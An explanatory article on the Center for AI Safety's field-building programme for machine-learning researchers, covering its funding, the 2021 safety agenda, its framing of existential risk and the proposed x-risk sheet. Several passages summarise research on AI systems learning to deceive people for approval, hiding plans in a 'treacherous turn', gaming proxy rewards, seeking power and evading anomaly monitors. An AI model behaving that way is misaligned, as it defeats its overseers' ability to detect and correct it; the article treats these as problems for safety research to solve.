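# The Center for AI Safety's machine learning safety programme and its existential-risk analyses of research papers

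## What the programme was and what would show that it changed minds

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that researches the safety of artificial intelligence and tries to get more people to do the same. Dan Hendrycks, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022 and directs it. Its main audience at the start was researchers in machine learning (ML), in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. From 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and then CAIS, aimed a series of projects at these researchers: a research agenda, a course, a workshop at a major conference, several prizes, and a proposed questionnaire on which researchers would explain how a paper of theirs affects the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Such work is usually called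 field-building, which means bringing more people into a research area or changing what they study.

Much of the programme paired problems that ML researchers already knew, such as making an image classifier hard to fool, with explicit talk of catastrophe. Meeting the stated aim of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) would not fully show whether this pairing made anyone more concerned about catastrophe. In a 2022 hiring post, CAIS said it wanted most ML researchers to know the arguments for risk from AI and a good share of them to work directly on safety problems. Researchers can know an argument without accepting it, and they may take up a safety problem because it is interesting or because somebody pays for it, so CAIS could have reached this aim without convincing anyone. It did also want attitudes to change. Its *$20K in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials*, an announcement from the same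 year, includes the hope that fewer people would roll their eyes at the subject.

### How ML researchers publish and compete

ML researchers publish mostly at conferences, while other fields use journals. One of the largest conferences is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987. NeurIPS (2025) reported 15,390 attendees in 2022 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, when the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submitted papers, roughly one in four.

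Workshops are smaller, less formal meetings on a single research area, held alongside the main programme. Outside researchers propose them and, if the conference agrees, run them independently, with their own call for papers. Researchers whose papers are accepted present them to the other participants. NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 477 workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting. The format suits a small organisation with a message because the organisers choose the theme, can attach prizes, and don't have to persuade the main conference to adopt their views. A workshop on existential risk at NeurIPS is therefore poor evidence that the thousands of people attending the conference care about the subject.

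Benchmarks and competitions matter for a different reason, because ML researchers judge progress by scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed marking rule, so any laboratory can run its model and compare the result with others. A prize competition adds a deadline and money. In the Trojan Detection Competition that CAIS lists for NeurIPS 2022, entrants could win without holding any opinion about extinction. Their task was to find Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when a secret condition is met.

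### Existential risk and ML safety

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) defines an existential risk, or x-risk, as one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent loss of control over our own affairs would also qualify. According to the paper, many people thought existential risk from AI was improbable, and some estimates put it at a single-digit percentage over the next century.

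Such risks differ from others because they allow no second attempt, which Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate with a measure from reliability engineering. A system that works with probability *p* has *k* "nines" of reliability, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*). A 99% success rate gives two nines and 99.9% gives three. Most products reach a point where more nines aren't worth pursuing. There is no such point when a single failure is final, and each further nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. If catastrophe occurs at random at a constant rate, one more nine makes the expected lifetime of civilisation ten times longer.

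ML safety is the umbrella term for the research that CAIS wanted people to do. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, define it as ML research that makes the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and "long-tail" risks, the latter being rare events with large consequences. It has four areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika tie each of them to a rough formula, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact:

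- Robustness is the ability to withstand attackers and unusual events, such as a stop sign that hangs at an angle. It lowers vulnerability.
- Monitoring covers the detection of misuse, of odd predictions and of functions hidden inside a model. It lowers exposure to hazards.
- Alignment means building models that represent human values, which are hard to write down, and pursue them safely. It makes the model itself less of a hazard.
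- Systemic safety uses ML to reduce risks in how people handle and deploy AI systems, for example through better defence against cyberattacks. It can act on all three factors. Early versions of the 2021 agenda called it "external safety".

None of the four definitions mentions extinction, so someone who had spent ten years on robustness was already doing ML safety, perhaps without having heard the term. This makes it harder to count the people the programme won over.

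### An earlier attempt, and where CAIS departed from it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already presented safety as ordinary engineering. It set out five research problems about accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The first two were how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because that is the quicker route (side effects) and from switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The others were how to supervise it when checking its work takes a lot of time, let it experiment without putting a wet mop into a socket, and trust it on a factory floor after training it in an office. Amodei and colleagues knew of the public debate about superintelligent machines but did not base their argument on it. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively,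 and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

The later agenda was broader. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the 2016 paper deals more directly with alignment and robustness, while Hendrycks and colleagues also cover monitoring and systemic effects. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, so the two agendas were not the work of rival groups.

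CAIS's more important departure, for the question of changing minds, was to name existential risk explicitly to the ML audience, which it did more in 2022 than in 2021. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that much of the 2021 agenda's academic readership would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* advertised it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top ML conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks, and they set aside prize money for authors who did so. CAIS has since broadened the description of its mission, from "safety and x-risk" in a 2022 hiring post to the title of its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.

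### Money and dates

Most of the money on public record came from two sources. One was FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), published in the week FTX collapsed, reported that the exchange was a major donor to AI safety research. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, according to a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* places the payments between May and September of that year. FTX went bankrupt in November, and in October 2023 its new management asked a court to make CAIS hand over information about the money. The collapse also led CAIS to cancel a competition. The Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* had promised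 between $100,000 and $500,000, with support from the regranting programme of the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm.

The other source was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. It had backed Hendrycks before CAIS existed. His talk abstract, *ML Safety*, lists an Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship among the sources of support for his research. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5,160,000 in November 2022, the month the FTX money vanished. It also lists further general support of $4,025,729 in 2023 and an exit grant of $1,866,559 in October 2023. Separately, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. It gives only a combined total, so the amount spent on prizes is unknown. Good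 Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the award to February 2023, after the conference. The four grants add up to about $12.5 million.

Most of the table below is based on CAIS's own accounts: a list of its projects (*CAIS Field Building*), a 2023 year-end newsletter (*AISN #28*), and a report on its first summer course (*ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*).

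| Date | Part of the programme | Money and scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Research agenda for ML safety | No sum given | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| June 2022 | Proposal for an "x-risk sheet", the questionnaire for authors | No sum given | Hendrycks and Mazeika |
| Summer 2022 | ML Safety Scholars, a summer course | 63 graduates | Center for AI Safety |
| 2022 | Bounty for public explainers | $20,000, at $2,000 per winner | Center for AI Safety |
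| 2022 | Prize for benchmark ideas, which CAIS cancelled | $100,000 to $500,000 promised, from the Future Fund | Center for AI Safety |
| 2022 | Adversarial robustness prizes at ECCV, a computer vision conference | Three best-paper awards | Center for AI Safety |
| Late 2022 | ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS | $100,000, half of it for discussing existential risk | *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* |
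| Late 2022 | NeurIPS competition prizes | Part of a $1,433,000 grant | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | Free computing cluster for safety researchers | About 200 users on 63 projects by November 2023 | Center for AI Safety |
| 2023 | Philosophy fellowship of seven months | A dozen philosophers; the same $1,433,000 grant | Center for AI Safety |
| 2023 | Two online cohorts of the ML safety course | About 100 people | Center for AI Safety |
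| 2023 | Second Trojan Detection Competition | Over 125 teams, over 3,400 submissions | Center for AI Safety |
| 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, an open letter | Hundreds of signatories | Center for AI Safety |
| Among active projects | SafeBench, a benchmark competition; student scholarships | $250,000 in prizes; $2,000 per student | Center for AI Safety |

These numbers are small compared with the size of the field. CAIS helped to organise a social event on ML safety at NeurIPS 2023, and roughly 300 researchers came, under 2% of the conference's 16,382 attendees. They were presumably not a random sample of those attendees.

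### Writing, working and believing

A programme like this can affect what researchers write, what they work on and what they believe, and it is easy to mistake a change in one for a change in another. In an invented example, Lena is a doctoral student who studies how image classifiers handle unfamiliar pictures. A workshop offers money for explaining how a paper bears on existential risk. She spends two evenings on the arguments, writes a clear and accurate page, and wins a prize. Her writing has changed, but she goes back to the same classifiers and would still tell a friend that the chance of extinction from AI is about zero. Two years later a grant leads her to work on Trojan detection, which changes her research but not her estimate. She could as easily have come home from the workshop frightened and kept the same research because of her supervisor and her half-finished thesis.

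The outcomes also need different evidence. Papers show what people write and, roughly, what they work on. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers from ML conferences. An automated classifier put each paper into one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to it, and a separate pass searched the full text for the organisations and funders behind the work. Such data can show how the field has grown, and perhaps how often acknowledgements mention CAIS, but not whether an author fears extinction.

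Finding out what people believe generally requires asking them about their beliefs. CAIS surveyed the laboratories that used its computing cluster, and 70% of respondents said their project would have been impossible at its current scope without it. That is useful information about their work, although the respondents were getting free computing from CAIS. It has no bearing on whether they had become more concerned.

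### What a good test would need

To test whether the programme changed beliefs, evaluators should start by asking the same people the same question before and after it, such as what probability they give to AI causing human extinction this century. Asking only at the end whether the course made them more concerned relies on their memory and on their willingness to tell the teacher that it didn't.

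It also needs a comparison group, because opinion was moving anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during that year's NeurIPS, and anyone who measured ML researchers' concern that autumn and again in the spring might have found a rise that owed nothing to CAIS. The standard remedy is to subtract:

effect = (change among participants) − (change in the comparison group)

As a hypothetical example, if participants go from an average of 5% to 12% while similar researchers outside the programme go from 5% to 10%, the programme accounts for two of the seven points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when one of them signed up for a course on AI risk. Choosing participants by lottery from among the applicants would address this problem, and any programme with more applicants than places could do so easily.

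The right comparison group depends on the question. To test the effect of the framing, the comparison group should get the same technical material without the talk of catastrophe. If it got nothing, the effect of the framing could not be separated from the effect of a summer's teaching or of being paid. From 2023 it also became hard to find researchers who had not encountered the message elsewhere, partly because CAIS's own Statement on AI Risk made the front page of the *New York Times*.

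The last requirement is follow-up after the payment or the course has ended. An author hoping for a prize has a reason to sound concerned, and a student still in the class has a weaker one. Some months later that reason is gone, but any real belief should remain. Follow-up can also be biased, because people who stayed in safety research are more likely to respond than people who left, so a low response rate will tend to make the programme look more effective than it was. The Center for AI Safety recognised the need for follow-up early, and said in its report on the 2022 summer course that it planned follow-up surveys to determine the longer-run effects.

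## The founders' reasoning: the same problems described with and without catastrophe

Hendrycks and his co-authors had no test of this kind to guide them in 2021, when they decided how to present safety to ML researchers. They relied on their own sense of the audience and left existential risk almost entirely out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The following year, Hendrycks described most of the same problems as ways to prevent a permanent catastrophe.

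### Twelve problems for working engineers

Hendrycks and colleagues began with reasons that most engineers would accept. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. They pointed out that the internet was designed without safety or security in mind, and that decades of patches have not made up for it. ML also needs its own safety methods, because a trained model consists of learned numbers that nobody can read and correct line by line. They did not trust competition to produce safe systems either. Boeing, for example, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

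They then set out twelve problems across the four areas of ML safety. In robustness, they wanted systems to cope with rare events and deliberate attacks. Their example of a rare event was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd movements in the market and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They suggested benchmarks of unusual situations, including some that people find hard, and research on "competent errors", such as an automated assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination.

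Researchers had already written extensively about deliberate attacks, mostly about one simplified game. An attacker takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and adds a disturbance *δ* to make the model misclassify it. The disturbance must satisfy ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is a small limit on its size and *p* determines how to measure that size. If *p* is infinity, no single pixel may change by more than *ε*. Hendrycks and colleagues thought researchers relied too heavily on this game. Someone smuggling malware past a detector has no reason to make the file look almost identical to a harmless one, and someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the picture. The authors asked for work on attacks that people can see and on attacks that the defender has not anticipated.

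Monitoring covers detecting anomalies, making a model's outputs represent what it knows, and finding hidden functions. A weather model is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it predicts a 70% chance of rain, and operators need calibrated probabilities to know when to overrule a model. The authors also wanted language models to stop giving fluent but fabricated explanations. Hidden functions include trojans, which somebody plants deliberately, and unplanned abilities, such as the arithmetic that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model picked up as it grew. Some hidden functions might evade inspection. The authors mentioned cars that Volkswagen built to evade emissions monitoring, and simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when experimenters were watching. A capable AI system, they wrote, might likewise learn to deceive people because deception helps it win their approval.

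The alignment area has five problems. The first is that values such as wellbeing are hard to specify, so companies measure clicks and watch time instead. The second is that these values are hard to optimise, partly because what makes people happy in the short term often works against them later. The third is proxy gaming, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. In one boat-racing game, a program earned a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The fourth is value clarification, which means building systems that help people reason about unsettled ethical questions. A first milestone might be a high mark in a philosophy olympiad. The fifth is unintended consequences, for which the paper recommends training systems to prefer actions that are easy to reverse.

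For systemic safety, they suggested using ML to detect intruders, repair vulnerable software, and give political leaders better forecasts in a crisis. They observed that nuclear weapons were a dependable technology that became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil.

### Where the 2021 agenda mentions catastrophe

The word "existential" occurs once in the paper, in the title of another paper in the reference list. Hendrycks and colleagues used "catastrophe" or "catastrophic" five times in the main text. Three of these are in one paragraph about regulators who wait for a disaster before they act. The other two concern the close calls of the Cold War and organisations that are good at avoiding accidents.

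They were franker in the appendix, where they rated each problem for importance, neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress to expect). A problem gets the lowest rating for importance if progress on it reduces the risk of catastrophes, a higher one if progress directly reduces the risk of "potential permanent catastrophes", and the highest if those catastrophes are among the more plausible ones. A permanent catastrophe is more or less an existential risk, so they were already using existential risk to rate importance, though they left it out of the main text.

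Someone who knew the literature might have noticed other signs. The authors supported a remark about AI-assisted weapons research by citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about technologies that could destroy civilisation. They also raised the worry that a system may end up pursuing goals different from the ones its designers wrote down, which alignment researchers call inner optimisation. They introduced it with a maxim from a book on why systems fail, "intrasystem goals come first". Hendrycks later said in a comment in the Alignment Newsletter that they had used systems theory here because they expected it to be more convincing to others.

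Hendrycks and colleagues renamed external safety after the December 2021 version, but added no discussion of existential risk when they did so. The introduction and the section on robustness otherwise give the same reasons in both versions. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), which previewed three of the four areas for a wider readership, was milder still. It had pictures of birds on a road and a man whose glasses fool a door camera, and never used the word "catastrophe".

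### The restatement for people who already worried

Soon after the paper appeared, Hendrycks gave readers who already worried about existential risk a fuller account. In a comment in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, he explained how each problem bears on that risk. Several of his explanations refer to a "treacherous turn", in which a system conceals its plans until people can no longer correct it and then carries them out.

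| Problem in the 2021 agenda | Its bearing on existential risk, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|
| Rare events | A powerful system might go off the rails in a novel situation and start optimising the wrong thing |
| Deliberate attacks | Systems could exploit errors in whatever measure of human values people give them to maximise |
| Anomaly and misuse detection | Reveals deceptive or rogue systems, malicious users and engineered microorganisms |
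| Representative outputs | Honest models would avoid many treacherous turns |
| Hidden functions | Finding them also helps to avoid treacherous turns |
| Value learning | Powerful systems will need a superhuman grasp of human values, though how superhuman is unclear |
| Translating values into action | Necessary for safe outcomes |
| Proxy gaming | "Obvious" |
| Value clarification | People who choose their values badly may lock them in for good |
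| Unintended consequences | Keeps models from accidentally working against human values |
| Cybersecurity | The spread of stolen advanced models may be worse than nuclear proliferation |
| Informed decision-making | Leaders might otherwise rely on gut reactions in a crisis |

These are reasons to think a problem is relevant, not estimates of how much a given advance would lower the risk. Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledged this in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a longer restatement they published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize existential risk.) They gave several motives for each area and did not consider every one decisive, but they thought the motives together made a good case.

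The post is part of a series on what they called Pragmatic AI Safety, an approach that relies on ordinary empirical ML research. Like the 2021 agenda, it covers twelve areas, but three of them had no section of their own the year before:

- Power-averseness means training systems to avoid acquiring more power than a task needs. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system has a reason to seek it whatever its goal is, and one with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity. Only a handful of people worked on this, according to Hendrycks. He also passed on the objection that no army wants a weapon that limits its own power.
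- Transparency means understanding the inner workings of models well enough to predict what they will do. In 2021 the authors had deliberately avoided a general call for it and had asked for narrower things, such as honest outputs. In 2022 it got the post's longest list of criticisms and the lowest rating for tractability.
- Cooperative AI would make systems better at working with people and with one another. The hope is that many cooperating systems could together restrain one that seeks power.

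The 2021 agenda gives power-seeking and cooperation only a clause each. Proxy gaming, by contrast, later became less prominent. Hendrycks now doubted that it was a separate area, since for the moment it looked like a combination of robustness, anomaly detection and the search for unplanned abilities. The explicit framing therefore somewhat changed the selection of problems as well as the reasons for working on them, and it mostly added work that few people in mainstream ML were doing.

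### Anomaly detection as an alarm and as a watchdog

An anomaly detector gives each input a score for how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, the system alerts a person or falls back on a cautious default. According to Hendrycks, most researchers in the area try to get better scores from a model that is already trained. This is difficult because a classifier can confidently assign a picture to one of its categories when the picture belongs to none of them. In 2021, detectors for large images could not even reliably recognise random noise as unusual.

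Hendrycks and colleagues justified work on anomaly detection in 2021 by comparison with nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The organisations that run these are fairly good at avoiding disaster, and they depend on early warnings. A useful detector must catch most anomalies and seldom raise false alarms, because people who hear too many alarms stop responding to them. In an invented example, a system receives a million inputs a day, ten of them dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten real alarms and ten thousand false ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also mentioned misuse, including attempts to use ML for cyberattacks or for research on novel weapons.

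In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks listed much more alarming targets for detectors. They include rogue AI systems already doing small-scale harm, systems whose deception is hard to notice, and early signs of a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Detectors might also scan hospitals continually for engineered pathogens. At its best, a detector would be an "AI watchdog" that finds rogue systems with plenty of time to spare.

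In both cases, the post describes the same existing research, which is on recognising inputs from outside the training data, such as a species the model has never seen. Unlike an unfamiliar species, a deceptive AI system might well try to look normal. Detecting things that try to evade detection is called adversarial anomaly detection. It is the part of the problem most relevant to rogue AI, but Hendrycks reported that researchers paid it only slight attention.

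He also recorded stronger objections. Some people argue that a detector is useless if nobody can stop the dangerous system by the time it is detected. Others point out that a detector only protects people from a dangerous system without making the system less dangerous, or that better surveillance makes totalitarian rule more feasible. Hendrycks immediately answered one objection, that anomalies will become easy to detect as models become more intelligent. He wrote that it is difficult to argue that even a superintelligence would notice every unprecedented event as soon as it began.

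### Why the authors kept the risk implicit

Hendrycks was open about his view that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risks. He gave his fullest explanation to readers of the Alignment Newsletter. The 2021 agenda, he said, avoided the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) so as not to alienate anyone, and kept existential risks implicit to prevent "needless dismissiveness". He added that he would have enjoyed explaining at length why anomaly detection is indispensable against such risks.

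Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledged that this judgement about other people's attitudes came mainly from his own experience. They noted that nobody had surveyed experts' views on AI safety for some time, so personal impressions were the best evidence available. They believed that the field's history of broken promises had made talk of AGI disreputable, and that researchers who work on making models more capable have a motive to dismiss the danger, since otherwise they would have to feel guilty or change subject. Both explanations are plausible, but they don't show how many ML researchers would have stopped reading at the word "extinction", and the authors did not test a franker draft on part of their audience to find out.

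The muted framing also followed from how many researchers Hendrycks wanted to recruit. In the Alignment Newsletter, he set a target of more than a third of the ML research community working on safety. He wanted researchers to take AI at least as seriously as the safety of nuclear power plants. By his own manual count, about 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2021 were about safety. An increase of that size would need thousands of people who had no prior interest in existential risk. He did not think research agendas devoted only to AGI could attract them, and he expected support to grow "organically" from problems that fit into existing research. He proposed to win researchers over with interesting problems rather than philosophical argument, and to reward safety work with prestige.

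### From an interesting problem to concern about catastrophe

The agenda, the newsletter comment and the forum posts together amount to a theory of change in five steps. The founders argued for some steps much more fully than others.

1. Researchers take up a safety problem because it interests them. Hendrycks argued for this at some length in the Alignment Newsletter, mostly by pointing out that the alternative of AGI-only research was a "nonstarter" for most academics.
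2. Somebody turns the problem into a benchmark. This is the best supported step, since measurable goals have driven a good deal of progress in ML. Hendrycks even listed the lack of metrics among the criticisms of transparency research.
3. A community forms around the benchmark. He argued that many small improvements add up to safer systems and that a few devoted people cannot produce enough of them. The growth of anomaly detection, which he credited to years of community building, suggests that such a community can be built.
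4. The community changes the culture of the whole field. Hendrycks and colleagues gave some argument for this: cheap, ready-made safety methods are easier for companies to adopt and for regulators to demand. They hoped that people would one day expect safety of ML as they expect it of bridges. How a large number of robustness specialists would change the standards of everybody else they mostly took for granted.
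5. Researchers become concerned about catastrophe. For this step there is little more than a remark by Hendrycks in the Alignment Newsletter that a field which does not deal with the risks it already has will be harder to enlist against unprecedented ones.

Even if people who ignore existing risks are hard to interest in new ones, as that last remark suggests, people who work on existing risks won't necessarily go on to worry about new ones. A specialist in stop signs, for example, may feel that she has already done enough.

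Adversarial robustness offers a rough check, because the field had been through the first three steps before CAIS existed. It had standard problems, standard tests and many researchers. Hendrycks noted that by 2022 one paper in the area had more than 10,000 citations, about ten times as many as the most cited paper on anomaly detection. He still judged much of the academic audience unready to hear about existential risk. The check is rough because robustness researchers were only part of that audience and may have been more open to the subject than their colleagues. Hendrycks and his co-author were encouraged that the word "safety" was becoming more respectable through its association with robustness and reliability. That is some evidence of a change of culture, but the word may have become more respectable because it was losing its connection with extinction.

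The community strategy in the 2021 appendix fits this reading. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted trained personnel, a research community, agreed protocols, and partnerships between universities, industry and government, none of which requires anyone to change their mind about how likely a catastrophe is.

### The dispute over familiar problems

One objection to the strategy is that it recruits people who will never come to worry about existential risk. Hendrycks answered in the Alignment Newsletter that most of them don't need to. He argued that safer systems require many small improvements made quickly, and that these could not come from "just a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions". He accused the alignment community of territorialism and told it to welcome highly competent researchers who do not post on internet forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He warned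 that the community would fail to grow if it sneered at people whose work was useful for both near-term and long-term safety.

This is a fairly strong defence of the research, since a sound method for detecting trojans works equally well whatever its inventor believes. It is weaker where beliefs affect which version of a problem people choose. Someone worried about deceptive AI has a reason to study anomalies that hide, while someone who wants a publication can get one more easily by using beetles as the anomalies. Hendrycks reported the same complaint about robustness, where most researchers studied particular kinds of small disturbance and neglected unforeseen attacks. His remedy was to redirect the field. He saw an opportunity to steer trojan research towards existential risk because it was only five years old and not commonly associated with safety. If new benchmarks and prizes can redirect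 researchers, their beliefs matter less.

Critics also doubt that the familiar problems have much bearing on existential risk. Hendrycks set out their reasons under nearly every research area, though he did not endorse all of them. They argue that today's trojans mostly make a classifier give the wrong label, which may have little in common with a planned betrayal, and that researchers who study honesty goad models into telling contrived lies. Some critics would support only work that directly reduces the danger, so they object to calibration research, whose benefits are largely indirect.

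The founders had two replies. The first was to diversify. Hendrycks declined to name any single area as the most important and recommended a portfolio, parts of which might later prove intractable. His practical reason, mentioned in the Alignment Newsletter, was that when he asked well-informed researchers to comment on the 2021 agenda, some dismissed alignment problems that others considered critical. The second reply defended indirect effects. Hendrycks and his co-author observed that effective altruism had itself grown through community building, which is as indirect as anything in ML safety, and that far less money and fewer people would otherwise have been available. They also argued that a paradigm change in ML makes most techniques obsolete, while datasets, communities and safety culture survive it.

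One dissatisfied reader of the forum posts asked how an iterative process could help if the first misaligned AI system kills everyone. The founders' approach partly addresses this, because researchers iterate on small substitutes for the real danger before it arises. Its success depends on how closely the substitutes resemble that danger, which the critics dispute.

Another reader questioned the claim that few researchers worked on cooperative AI. The reader cited a paper reporting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The reader asked whether this work contributed to cooperative AI as people worried about existential risk understood it, and how it could do so better. No reply from the founders appears under the post. If Hendrycks was right that few people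 worked on the problem, he must have regarded most of those papers as being about something else, and sharing a topic would not guarantee that work bears on existential risk.

Some people also told Hendrycks to speak of "task preferences" rather than connect alignment with ethics, because the word "ethics" would intimidate technical researchers. He kept the connection because he considered task preferences, such as which of two summaries a person likes better, less fundamental than moral values and less likely to hold up in a greatly changed world. A year earlier he had been willing to leave out existential risk to suit the audience, but he evidently thought some changes of wording would also change the research.

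### From muted to explicit

By the middle of 2022 the founders were naming existential risk in a research paper as well as on forums. At the start of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced it as the extreme case of the "tail risks" described in general terms in the 2021 agenda. They stated that much AI safety research is motivated by reducing existential risk. They complained that the literature lacked a grounded discussion of it, and they supplied background material for newcomers along with the x-risk sheet.

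The change was partly a change of audience. In 2021, Hendrycks had been explicit about existential risk with readers of the Alignment Newsletter while being discreet with everyone else. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* was written for a forum where existential risk was already a standard topic, and Hendrycks and Mazeika offered their paper primarily as a guide for safety researchers. The NeurIPS workshop at the end of 2022 was a bolder step because it took the explicit version to a mainstream conference. Hendrycks explained why the academic audience of 2021 would not have listened, but he gave no reason to think it had since become more willing to.

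This also limits what we can learn from how the two versions were received. Academics mostly saw the muted version and people already worried about AI mostly saw the explicit one, so the readers could explain a difference in response as easily as the framing could.

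## The x-risk sheet: its questions, a worked example and its weaknesses

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a form that other researchers could fill in to make an explicit case for their safety research. The x-risk sheet, an appendix to their paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, has 15 questions about how a piece of research affects existential risk from AI. They called it "a possible x-risk sheet" and supplied a template for anyone interested. Much of the paper explains the concepts researchers need to answer the questions. Many of these concepts come from safety engineering, which tries to prevent fatal accidents in systems such as chemical plants and aircraft.

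### Risk, reliability and indirect causes

Each factor in the paper's risk formula offers a way to make something safer. The owners of a chemical plant, for example, can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika then add a fourth term:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

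If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the formula would make the risk "limitlessly great". Taken literally, this would make every existential risk infinite, however unlikely, so they could not be ranked. The formula is more useful for identifying places to intervene than for calculating risk.

Suppose civilisation has a 99.8% chance of getting through any given year without a permanent catastrophe. In nines of reliability, that is *k* = −log₁₀(1 − 0.998) = −log₁₀(0.002) ≈ 2.7, and the catastrophe comes after 500 years on average. One more nine cuts the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.02% and lengthens the average wait to 5,000 years. This assumes that the risk is the same every year, which the paper acknowledges is simplistic. The sheet has no space for the probability or the number of nines, so authors never have to estimate what fraction of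 a nine their work might add.

The distinction between direct and diffuse effects shaped the sheet much more. Research has a direct effect if it removes or weakens a particular failure, as a method for deleting trojans does. It has a diffuse effect if it improves the conditions in which people build and run AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika list many such conditions, including developers' attitudes towards safety, the cost of safety features, the size and budget of safety teams, and the competition that tempts companies to cut corners. A better anomaly detector, for example, could reduce false alarms so that operators keep paying attention to the real ones, even if nobody can ever name an accident it prevented.

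They valued indirect routes partly because the systems they worried about did not exist yet. They argued that researchers can still influence these systems by publishing good benchmarks, making safety features easier to add and attacks harder to carry out, and preparing tested methods for use in a crisis. The paper quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

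### The balance between safety and capabilities

Research can make a model both safer and more capable, and it may be unclear whether the overall risk has fallen. By general capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika mean things like accuracy on typical tasks and the ability to reason or to plan a series of decisions. They point out that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent isn't necessarily honest or kind. A more intelligent model may make fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if its goals are bad or somebody misuses it.

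A capabilities externality is a gain in general ability that comes as a side effect of safety research. For example, training a language model on users' preferences, which may look like alignment work, tends to make the model smarter too, because users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. Better accuracy is a gain in capability, so the paper advises safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. Capabilities research can also improve safety as a side effect. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, makes models more robust as well as more accurate.

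Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves their chosen aspect of safety and how much it improves some correlate of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They illustrate this with a plot of various models' ImageNet accuracy against their skill at detecting anomalies. More accurate models tended to detect anomalies better, even without any effort to improve their detection.

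Suppose that five extra points of accuracy usually bring two extra points of detection (the numbers are invented). A researcher who gains two points of detection by making a model five points more accurate has only followed the trend, but one who gains them with no change in accuracy has made the model safer than it would have been by default. The plot suggested that such departures from the trend were possible in anomaly detection. The paper also uses the term safety-capabilities "ratio", but only loosely, because the two quantities have no common unit.

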